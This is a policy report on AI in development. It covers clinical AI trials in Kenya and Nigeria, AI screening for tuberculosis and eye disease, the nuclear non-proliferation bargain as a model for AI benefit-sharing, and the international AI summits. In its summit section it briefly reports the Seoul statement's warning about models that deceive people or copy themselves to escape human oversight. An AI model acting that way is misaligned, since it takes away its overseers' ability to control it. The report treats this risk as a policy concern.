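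In a randomised trial, Agweyu's team assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose officer had the tool, and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officer did not.

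These raw figures slightly favour the officers without AI, but the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. Officers with the tool saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at one clinic and only 90 of the 675 at another. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

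Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a British research centre involved in the trial, put this finding in the headline of its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). But patients did not clearly recover more often, so better notes alone are weak evidence of a health benefit.

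In safety checks, experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of AI advice that came with red alerts. They rated 92 per cent safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 pieces at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. In 716 cases, they thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice fully, partly or not at all was unjustified. The AI had flagged these cases as serious, so they are not typical visits, but the results suggest that a human decision-maker is a weaker safeguard than many AI policies assume.

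Six patients died during the trial and 27 went to hospital. Independent reviewers found no link to the tool, but the trial had too few patients to detect a small increase in deaths or other rare harms. About three patients in every 1,000 died or went to hospital, so even a tool that cut such events by a fifth would prevent fewer than one per 1,000. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients.

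Michigan Public (2026) reported a case that shows the kind of benefit the trial's main result could have missed. A clinical officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and, after an alert from AI Consult, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," Njeri said. Without the referral, the child might still have seemed fine two weeks later, in which case the trial would not have counted the missed diagnosis as a failure. One case cannot show how often the tool helps, but it is a good reason to follow patients for longer.

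The AI cost about 4 US cents per patient, excluding the cost of building the software, buying computers and training staff. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower with the AI, so it appears to save money before those other costs are counted.

Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback, which leaves less for AI to improve. A poorly run public clinic might gain more, or it might have nobody to notice when the AI's advice is wrong. Agweyu's team also warn that their results apply to one version of GPT-4o, a model that was more than a year old when *Nature Medicine* published the trial in June 2026.

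### Extra tests in Kano

In *An LLM's Medical Testing Recommendations in a Nigerian Clinic*, McPeak, Sautmann and colleagues (2024) studied the excessive testing in Nigeria that the World Bank links to rich-country training data, and whether better instructions to the model could reduce it. Abaluck's team, which included several of the same researchers, then told their model to avoid excessive testing. Their results show that part of the problem was testing the wrong patients.

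They worked in two private clinics in the city of Kano, with 660 patient visits between January and May 2025. Community health workers examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading the AI's comments. A physician examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment, so the AI's advice could not hurt anyone. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for three common conditions to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. This let them check the plans against what the patients actually had:

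| Condition | Tests ordered without AI | Tests ordered with AI | Tests ordered by physicians | Patients with symptoms and an abnormal result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% | 2.6% |
| Urinary infection | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Anaemia | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% | 10.9% |

The AI led health workers to order fewer malaria tests, which was sensible when so few patients had malaria. It also led them to order more tests for urinary infection and anaemia, but they did not clearly find more cases. Among 449 adults, workers added about 24 anaemia tests and missed roughly one fewer case, which could easily be due to chance. More adults had anaemia than the physicians tested for it, so some extra testing would have been reasonable if it had reached the right people.

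The study does not establish that rich-country training data caused these changes. Such data could explain both, because doctors in rich countries rarely see malaria and can easily order routine blood and urine tests, but the instruction to limit testing may also have played a part. The season certainly mattered. Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality* that the study took place outside malaria season. Advice to test less for malaria could be dangerous a few months later, and the World Bank points out that the model had no local or seasonal information about disease.

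The AI also received only what the health worker had written down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms the physician had noted, its advice improved only slightly. Audio recordings of consultations might capture more, but nearly a quarter of the recordings in a Rwandan study were inaudible or incomplete.

Health workers said the tool helped them provide better care in 95 per cent of visits and reported an error in only 0.5 per cent. But the physicians, who did not know which plans had been written with AI, found errors in 64 per cent of the plans written without it and in almost as many of those written with it. Health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's.

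Abaluck's team also had university doctors review the written notes for 59 of the patients, chosen because the physicians had found serious problems in the original plan or a large difference between the two plans. The university doctors found errors in 63 per cent of the plans without AI and 48 per cent of those with it. The physicians who had examined these patients saw no clear improvement with AI. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The university doctors may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have doubted that the patients would keep up the extra treatment.

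This disagreement is a reason to be cautious about the error reductions in Korom's study, which also came from reviews of written records. It could also help explain why AI Consult improved notes in the later trial without clearly improving recovery. In the World Bank's edition of their paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that this kind of support for health workers "is not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries. But the health workers in Kano were better trained than most and knew that nobody would carry out their plans, so the tool might perform differently in ordinary use.

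### Screening for eye disease

The evidence for AI is stronger in the narrower job of reading medical images. Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and people who learn of the damage early can often avoid going blind. AI can grade a photograph of the retina within minutes in a clinic that has no eye specialist. The clinics in Bangladesh mentioned earlier used such a tool to screen 39.5 per cent more patients a day.

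In a 2020 paper, Emma Beede and colleagues studied how clinics in Thailand used a screening tool from Google Health. The tool rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because of the lighting. Nurses were supposed to send patients with rejected photographs to a specialist, but specialists were far away and hard to reach. Some nurses instead read the patient's medical history and sent home anyone who seemed unlikely to have the disease the tool screened for. The tool rejected photographs as a precaution, but as a result some patients were never properly screened.

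Rejected images can erase much of the gain from AI screening. Suppose a clinic screens 100 patients a day, and AI raises that to 140. If the software rejects a fifth of the photographs, only 112 patients get a result, and the gain falls from 40 per cent to 12 per cent. A ministry that counted photographs taken would still record a 40 per cent gain. By reducing rejections, better lamps might help these patients more than a more accurate model would.

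In Rwanda, patients who got an immediate result from AI were 30 per cent more likely to follow up a referral than those who waited for a person to grade their images. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has modelled the value of health AI, likewise finds that the gains from diagnostic tools often come from treating more patients rather than from greater accuracy.

### Choosing a threshold for tuberculosis

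Tuberculosis is curable, but it kills more than a million people a year. Chest X-rays can reveal it before a patient has symptoms, but low-income countries together have fewer than 1,000 radiologists to read them. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended AI as an alternative to human readers since 2021.

The software gives each X-ray a score for how likely it is to show tuberculosis. Health officials choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it has a laboratory test to confirm the disease. A lower threshold catches more cases but sends more people without tuberculosis for a test. Sensitivity is the share of people with tuberculosis whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software clears.

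Suppose, with invented figures, that a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Specificity | 70% | 90% |
| Cases found | 95 | 80 |
| Cases missed | 5 | 20 |
| Needless laboratory tests | 2,970 | 990 |

The low threshold finds 15 more cases but leads to 1,980 more needless tests, or 132 for each extra case. At 10 dollars a test, each extra case costs 1,320 dollars to find. That may be good value for a deadly disease that spreads through the air, if the laboratory can handle the extra tests. If only 10 of the 10,000 people had tuberculosis, the same change would find one or two more cases, at about ten times the cost per case. A threshold that suits a crowded prison could therefore be a poor choice for a village with little tuberculosis, even with the same software.

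The value of AI also depends on what it replaces. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, a government assessment found that Qure.ai's X-ray software, qXR, was more accurate and cheaper than radiologists. Staff at mobile clinics in Nigeria already screened people by asking about their symptoms. When portable X-ray machines and AI were added, they found only eight more cases, and the cost of screening rose considerably. The Nigerian programme had to pay for the machines as well as the software, whereas the Indian clinics were already taking X-rays.

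### One test for safety and benefit

Diplomats often discuss AI safety and AI development in separate meetings, but for clinics the same test covers most of both. In the tuberculosis example, sensitivity measures the share of tuberculosis patients the tool finds, which is the benefit, and therefore also the share it misses, who are wrongly reassured, which is the danger. Agweyu's team likewise used one trial to look for both better recovery and harm. A government that pays for such a trial to decide whether AI is worth buying also gets much of the near-term safety testing it needs, although detecting rare harms requires a far larger trial.

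Few governments can run these tests. In the World Bank's survey, 80 per cent of low- and lower-middle-income countries had either no way to evaluate how well their AI systems perform or only basic measures such as usage figures. Usage figures would have made the Kano tool look like a success, because health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients after reading its advice. It took a second examination of every patient, laboratory tests, and money from the Gates Foundation and the World Bank to find out that the changes did little good.

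Kenya is better placed because researchers from a long-standing partnership between the Kenya Medical Research Institute and the Wellcome Trust, a British foundation, helped lead the Penda trial. Other countries would need outside help or a shared service.

Tuberculosis software offers a model for sharing the work of testing clinical AI. By 2025 several products had passed independent tests for the WHO, so a health ministry does not have to repeat all of that testing. It still needs to choose a threshold and check the software on its own patients, but that is a much smaller job. Governments could ask for a similar arrangement for AI that advises on whole consultations, and include it in any offer of capacity-building.

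Countries could also pool their patients in a joint trial. Penda enrolled 9,691 people in about twelve weeks, so eleven clinic networks of its size could enroll more than 100,000 in the same time, enough to start detecting modest effects on hospital admissions and deaths. The countries would have to agree on what to measure and keep the model unchanged during the trial, and the supplier would have to accept that they might publish unfavorable results.

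## The nuclear bargain of peaceful technology in return for safeguards

Since the 1950s, countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons and let inspectors check have been able to claim help with nuclear medicine, farming and electricity. This is the longest-running exchange of development technology for safety commitments, and several proposals for AI copy it.

### Atoms for Peace and an agency with two jobs

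On 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency for peaceful uses, including medicine, agriculture and "abundant electrical energy in the power-starved areas of the world". The programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, also had a security purpose. *Controlling the "Absolute Weapon"* (Brown, 2012) says the new agency was supposed to make countries less inclined to seek nuclear weapons.

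The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with a double mandate. It promotes nuclear technology, partly through technical cooperation, meaning training, equipment and expert advice. It also runs safeguards, the inspections and accounts that check whether anyone has diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards start from a simple sum:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

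Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should then hold 105 kg. If inspectors measure 104.5 kg, the gap may be measurement error. If they measure 97 kg, 8 kg is missing, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

Nuclear material accounting resembles the checks that Kenya's central bank could make on M-Pesa's trust account, but it covers only material that a government declares. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected facilities until the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

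The development benefits have been real but uneven. In the 1990s, an IAEA-backed project released sterilised males to wipe out tsetse flies, which spread a deadly cattle disease, and succeeded on Zanzibar's main island. Nuclear power has spread much less than Eisenhower hoped. Africa still has only one operating nuclear power station, in South Africa.

### Who gives what to whom

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made the exchange a legal obligation for most of the world. It has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Five of them (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. Four articles contain most of the bargain:

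| Article | Who owes the duty | What they owe | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | Every party except the five | Never to make or acquire nuclear weapons | IAEA inspectors, under Article III |
| III | Every party except the five; also all exporters | To accept safeguards on all civilian nuclear material, and to export only under safeguards | IAEA inspectors |
| IV | Countries able to help | The "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology | Nobody |
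| VI | All parties, chiefly the five | To negotiate in good faith towards disarmament | Nobody |

Countries without nuclear weapons accepted duties that inspectors can check in return for promises that set no amounts or dates, and most later disputes stem from that difference.

The bargain is strictly an exchange, because the benefits depend on a country's behaviour. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the right to peaceful technology only if a country keeps its promise not to seek weapons, and the IAEA's board can cut off help. In 2007 the board suspended 22 of the agency's 55 technical projects in Iran. The agenda for the treaty's 2026 review conference, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), also groups the right to peaceful technology with the safeguards article. However, most reactors and fuel come from individual governments and companies,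 which set their own terms.

### The Canadian reactor in India

India's first nuclear test shows what can happen when those terms are weak. In 1955 Canada offered India a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth development aid scheme for South and South-East Asia. The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons so the reactor can run on natural uranium. The reactor, CIRUS, started up near Bombay in 1960. India used it to train scientists and make isotopes for research and medicine.

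CIRUS also made plutonium. A reactor of this type produces roughly one gram for each megawatt of heat sustained for a day. Running at its full 40 megawatts for 200 days a year, it would make about 8 kg annually, enough for one bomb. In the 1960s India built a plant to separate the plutonium from the used fuel. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from CIRUS.

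In its 1956 supply agreement with Canada, India had promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and it had made a similar promise about the American heavy water. But the Canadian agreement gave no one the right to inspect the reactor, as the IAEA did not yet exist. It also did not specify whether an explosion could be peaceful, and it set no penalty for breaking the promise. India also learned to make the reactor's fuel, so Canada could not shut the reactor down by withholding fuel.

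India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The term was more plausible then than it is now, because American and Soviet engineers had studied using nuclear blasts to dig canals, and Article V of the treaty provided for sharing the benefits of peaceful explosions. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would not regard such a test as peaceful, but India had never agreed to this view and had not joined the treaty.

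Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976. The main exporters began meeting in London in 1975 and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under their 1978 guidelines, buyers had to accept safeguards and rule out nuclear explosions of any kind, and suppliers were to be cautious about selling plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. From 1992 the group generally required buyers without recognised weapons status to put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. These measures did not recover the plutonium India had made in CIRUS, the reactor Canada had supplied, which India ran until 2010.

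In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for safeguards on all nuclear facilities, although India had tested more weapons in 1998 and still had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In return, India put more of its civilian reactors under safeguards. But countries that had given up nuclear weapons could see that India was getting much the same trade while keeping its own.

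### Does civilian help spread weapons?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) tested whether India was typical, using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Fuhrmann compared countries year by year, controlling for factors such as wealth and military disputes, and found that those with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists, raised the odds.

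India fits the pattern. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later. This gave India a motive to build its own bomb, and the Canadian reactor made that easier.

The design cannot fully separate the effect of help from the reasons for seeking it. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for reactors and training, so the wish for weapons could lead to the agreements. The design also counts an agreement to exchange a few students the same as one to build a reactor. Weapons programmes are rare. If help raised the yearly chance of starting one from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000 (invented figures), the risk would quadruple, but 996 of every 1,000 countries helped would still not start one that year.

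In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the IAEA's own assistance projects from the early 1970s to 2001. They found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel. The same doubt about cause applies, because governments that already wanted weapons may have requested those projects. Still, the result suggests that what an agency shares matters a great deal. An agency can supply a cancer clinic with radiation equipment without helping a country build a plant that separates plutonium.

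Fuhrmann's critics replied in the same journal (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues 2010, *Correspondence*). Kroenig's own research had traced the spread of weapons more narrowly to help with bomb designs or the production of bomb material. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civilian cooperation may often hold back a developing country's weapons capacity. In Hymans's main case, Yugoslavia, foreign contacts gave scientists other research to do and a way to leave the country. One country is weak evidence that this happens often, but the argument shows a weakness in the statistics, which rest on the assumption that trained people remain available to their government.

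The most useful reply is *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017). Miller accepts that nuclear power makes it technically easier to build a bomb, but argues that it also makes a secret programme easier to detect and gives a government more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may depend on foreign fuel. Miller studied energy programmes and Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements, so both could be right. A research reactor with no inspectors, like CIRUS, gives a country the means to build a bomb but creates much less dependence than a safeguarded power station that needs imported fuel every year.

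Inspections are probably the bargain's most valuable result. Few governments would welcome foreign inspectors without getting something in return, and the offer of technology gave them a reason to agree. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The inspectors could not stop the weapons program, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, but other governments had years of warning.

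Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than analysts feared in the 1960s. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) calls this record impressive by historical standards. The treaty helped keep the number down, but so did American and Soviet pressure on allies and American promises to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan.

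### The complaint of developing countries

Developing countries have long argued that they kept their side of the bargain and got too little in return. In May 2026 Indonesia spoke for the treaty's members in the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the main military alliances. The movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) calls peaceful technology an integral part of the "grand bargain" and objects to "undue restrictions" by exclusive export control groups. It also asks for more money for the IAEA's technical cooperation, including unfunded projects, and for help with the Sustainable Development Goals.

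The group also claims a right to the full fuel cycle, including the plants that suppliers have been most reluctant to sell since 1974. In a second statement, it argues that a country that accepts comprehensive safeguards should face no restrictions. This argument has a basis in Article IV. Suppliers can answer that inspectors only detect a diversion, and that a country with its own enrichment plant could make bomb material soon after expelling the inspectors.

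This complaint changes little from year to year. The group filed working papers on the "inalienable right" to nuclear energy in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to lists kept by the disarmament organization Reaching Critical Will (the earliest is *Working papers submitted to the 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee*). The group filed another in 2026. It has also begun to warn that a newer technology, small modular reactors, must not become a pretext for new conditions on access.

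Disarmament has caused more trouble at the conferences that review the treaty every five years. The 1990 conference ended without a final declaration, mainly because of disputes over disarmament and nuclear testing, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so countries without nuclear weapons could no longer let it lapse.

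The NPT review conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed to agree on a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames each failure on a single regional dispute. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) identifies these as a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station in 2022, and Iran in 2026. In 2026 the United States insisted on stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Those facilities were under safeguards, so the attacks also raised the question of what protection a country gains by admitting inspectors.

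The talks collapsed on 22 May because of regional disputes, but by then the draft had lost much of what countries without nuclear weapons wanted. Chatham House reports that the five nuclear-weapon states forced the removal of a call for them to begin disarmament negotiations. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February. The United Nations lists other cuts, including the principle that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely did not let the five keep their weapons indefinitely. The draft also lost a reference to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

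*A Broken Bargain* (2026), by the British think tank BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat disarmament and non-proliferation as separate duties, which weakens confidence in both. Disputes over peaceful technology did not cause any of the three conferences to fail, but six months later Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist* (2026) still listed peaceful uses among the subjects that divide members. The treaty and its inspections remain legally in force regardless of what happens at the conferences.

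### Proposals for a similar bargain over AI

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Dennis, Manning and colleagues suggest that the United States could propose an AI agreement modelled on Atoms for Peace. Members would commit to safe development and keep high-risk frontier models away from non-members. In return they would get a share of AI's benefits, which could take several forms. The forms differ in whether the provider could take the benefit back from a country that broke its promises:

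| What a country could receive | Can the provider take it back? |
|---|---|
| Money, such as a share of company profits or tax revenue | Future payments only |
| Use of models that run on the provider's servers | Yes, at once |
| Models to download and run locally | No |
| Computing time in the provider's data centres | Yes, at once |
| Chips for a data centre of its own | Rarely, though the provider can stop further sales |
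| Training, data and technical methods | No |

Benefits that are easy to withdraw give the provider the most power to enforce a safety promise, but they also leave the recipient most dependent. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefits for coercion or break their promises. For example, a health ministry that had built its clinics' advice service on a foreign model could lose the service over an unrelated dispute. Money is the safest benefit to share because it doesn't directly spread dangerous capabilities, and a proposed UN fund for AI would provide it.

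In return, governments could adopt common safety standards, protect models and chips from theft, help enforce export controls, and give up trying to build their own frontier models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a tougher scheme, from earlier work by Robert Trager and others, in which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

Other proposals would set up a shared institution. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint laboratory whose members share the benefits, with security checks on its researchers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a body that would buy or build AI for people companies neglect.

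Most developing countries have little to give up in a similar deal on AI. In the 1960s, a fair number of governments might have built a bomb within a decade or two. Few governments could train a frontier model today, so a promise from the rest not to do so is of little value to others. The promise would mean more from a country with large data centres or a serious AI industry.

Dennis and colleagues argue that, for such countries, a credible share of the benefits could be worth more than a risky attempt to win the race. Suppose, with invented figures, that winning is worth 100, a country has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and the attempt takes resources worth 5. Racing is then worth 5 on average (0.10 × 100 − 5), so an offer worth 8 is better. If the country thinks the provider has only an even chance of delivering, the offer is worth 4 and the country races. If the shared technology raises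 the country's chance of winning to 20 per cent, racing is worth 15, and even a reliable offer of 8 is too low. Dennis and colleagues cite models of competition in which sharing technology makes racing more attractive in this way, which is a reason to share money or finished services instead of the means to build AI systems.

### Why AI is harder to exchange for safety

The most obvious difference between nuclear material and AI models is that models can be copied. To build a bomb, a country needs kilograms of material that is hard to make and can be weighed. A trained AI model is a computer file that anyone who obtains it can copy in hours, and an inventory would show nothing missing because the original stays where it was. Keeping a model on the provider's servers helps, but customers can still use its answers to train an imitation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* notes that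 companies may restrict access for this reason, which can also block socially useful applications.

Private ownership makes the offer less certain. In the 1950s the American government controlled the nuclear material and know-how that it offered to share. Chesterman stresses that today a few companies decide what frontier AI to build and when to release it, so a government would have to buy access from them or compel them to provide it. Government policy can also reverse quickly. In January 2025 the United States put export controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some advanced models, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule. A country asked to accept safety duties for twenty years would want a firmer promise of access.

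Verification is the weakest part of the nuclear analogy. Computing power is the closest equivalent to plutonium, because frontier models need very large numbers of advanced chips, and inspectors could count those chips and monitor how much work they do. But this would show only how much computing someone did, not whether the resulting model is dangerous. To find that out, inspectors would have to test the model, often with access to company secrets, and test it again after each update. Developers can also improve a trained model using far fewer chips than they needed to train it. Dennis and colleagues call for monitoring of safe development but say little about how inspectors would do it.

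Suppliers would also have to agree on terms. Nuclear exporters competed for customers until India's test pushed them to adopt common rules, and the Soviet Union joined the London talks even during the Cold War. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who gets AI's benefits. If only one of them attaches safety conditions, a country can choose the other as its supplier.

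Some sharing needs no bargain. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting now with low-risk help, such as digital infrastructure and AI tools for the development goals. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn that AI's current path could exclude billions of people from its benefits. Holding back a tuberculosis tool until a health ministry signs a frontier safety agreement would hurt patients without making frontier models safer.

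For more powerful systems, developing countries could draw on the experience of Articles IV and VI to ask for better terms. They could insist on stated sums and delivery dates, and on notice before a supplier withdraws a service. They could also ask the countries that host frontier developers to accept outside testing of those developers' models, with deadlines, before anyone else takes on new duties. Calls in autumn 2026 to control frontier models have made that request more pressing, since nearly all the companies that would have to comply are in the United States and China.

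## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

AI has no treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members meet every five years to review one another's promises. The nearest equivalent was a series of summits that governments began, according to TIME, to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. The first summit's declaration, issued at Bletchley Park in 2023, mentions safety throughout, but the fourth's, issued in New Delhi in February 2026, does not contain the word "safety".

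The early summit declarations covered both safety and development, and safety began to receive less attention a year before the New Delhi summit, soon after American policy changed. Development therefore did not clearly displace safety, even though New Delhi was also the first of these summits in the Global South.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union (EU) adopted the first declaration on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries included the United States and China, as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

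The Bletchley Declaration also addresses development. Its second paragraph covers health, education, food security and the UN Sustainable Development Goals. Later, the signatories welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and "address the development gap". They committed no money and set no deadlines for any of this.

A smaller group of countries and companies agreed that states should test new models before release, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies as participants. All ten countries were rich, and neither China nor India took part. Several governments also founded AI safety institutes to do such testing.

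The leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and annexed a plan for a network of safety institutes. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) contains the full set of texts.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement, issued a day later, had the most detailed wording on frontier safety. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU warned of models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work out the level at which such risks become severe and to have proposals ready before the next summit. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines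 and Rwanda signed. The statement also has three paragraphs on inclusivity, including training and joint research with developing countries.

In Seoul, sixteen AI developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, also signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. They promised to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

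### The turn in Paris

France hosted the third summit in February 2025, with India as co-host. The summit's declaration was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Singh and colleagues list 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as endorsers, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 64, including the Vatican. The signatories' priorities included open and trustworthy AI, jobs, sustainability and avoiding market concentration. The summit mainly produced philanthropic initiatives, notably Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest.

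Frontier safety had little place in the Paris programme. Safety was formally one of five tracks, but the organisers dropped the safety panels at the last minute, according to *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a report by the consultancy DGA Group. The scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio had been one of Seoul's main results, but the session on it became a side event.

US Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, The Times reported that the United States had insisted on a statement without references to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The United States still refused to sign, which many observers attributed partly to the language on diversity and inclusion. Britain also refused, but on the grounds that the text was too vague about global governance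 and did not address the harder questions of national security.

Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both continued to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, so their work changed less than the new names suggest.

### What governments agreed in New Delhi

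India organised its summit around people, planet and progress, and set up seven working groups. They covered skills, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, energy efficiency and resilience, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good.

Reports give between 86 and 92 endorsers for the declaration, mainly because countries kept joining. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and mentioned two international organisations separately, which together make up the official total of 88 on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala raised it to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The current list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for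 Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

Three African countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Twelve endorsed New Delhi's, though Nigeria and South Africa are not on the list.

The declaration contains nothing on catastrophic harm, dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Two of its 19 paragraphs concern "secure and trusted AI". There, governments recognised the importance of security, voluntary industry-led measures, and policies "that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". Most of the other paragraphs are about making AI cheaper, spreading successful projects and training people to use it.

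The promises on development are nearly as weak. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration and never in Bletchley's. Governments "take note of" the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which in diplomatic language means neither approving nor rejecting it. The charter promotes access to basic AI resources and support for local innovation. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it, but the declaration gives no funding amounts, quantities of computing power or delivery dates. Developing countries complain of the same weakness in the nuclear treaty's promise of peaceful technology.

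The large sums at the summit were for India itself. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, reports 250 billion dollars in announcements. About 84 per cent of that came from the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani, which pledged 110 billion and 100 billion dollars for AI infrastructure over seven years or more.

The working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of tools for testing AI, meant mainly for the Global South. The name changed to the Trusted AI Commons during negotiations, but the design still included benchmarks, methods for auditing a system or reducing its bias, and guides to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. India would host a small secretariat, and a steering group would meet twice a year.

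According to CPPR, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the framework by the end of the month. The countries included Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Nigeria, Singapore and Britain, but not the United States. A ministry in Tanzania could use such tools to check whether software for awarding benefits treats people fairly, without designing its own test. But governments are not obliged to run the test, and companies are not obliged to fix any problems it reveals. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* argues that countries need legal, social and institutional reforms as well as technical tools, but a shared website cannot supply those reforms.

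Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, so that governments can study the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to test their models better in languages and cultures they had neglected.

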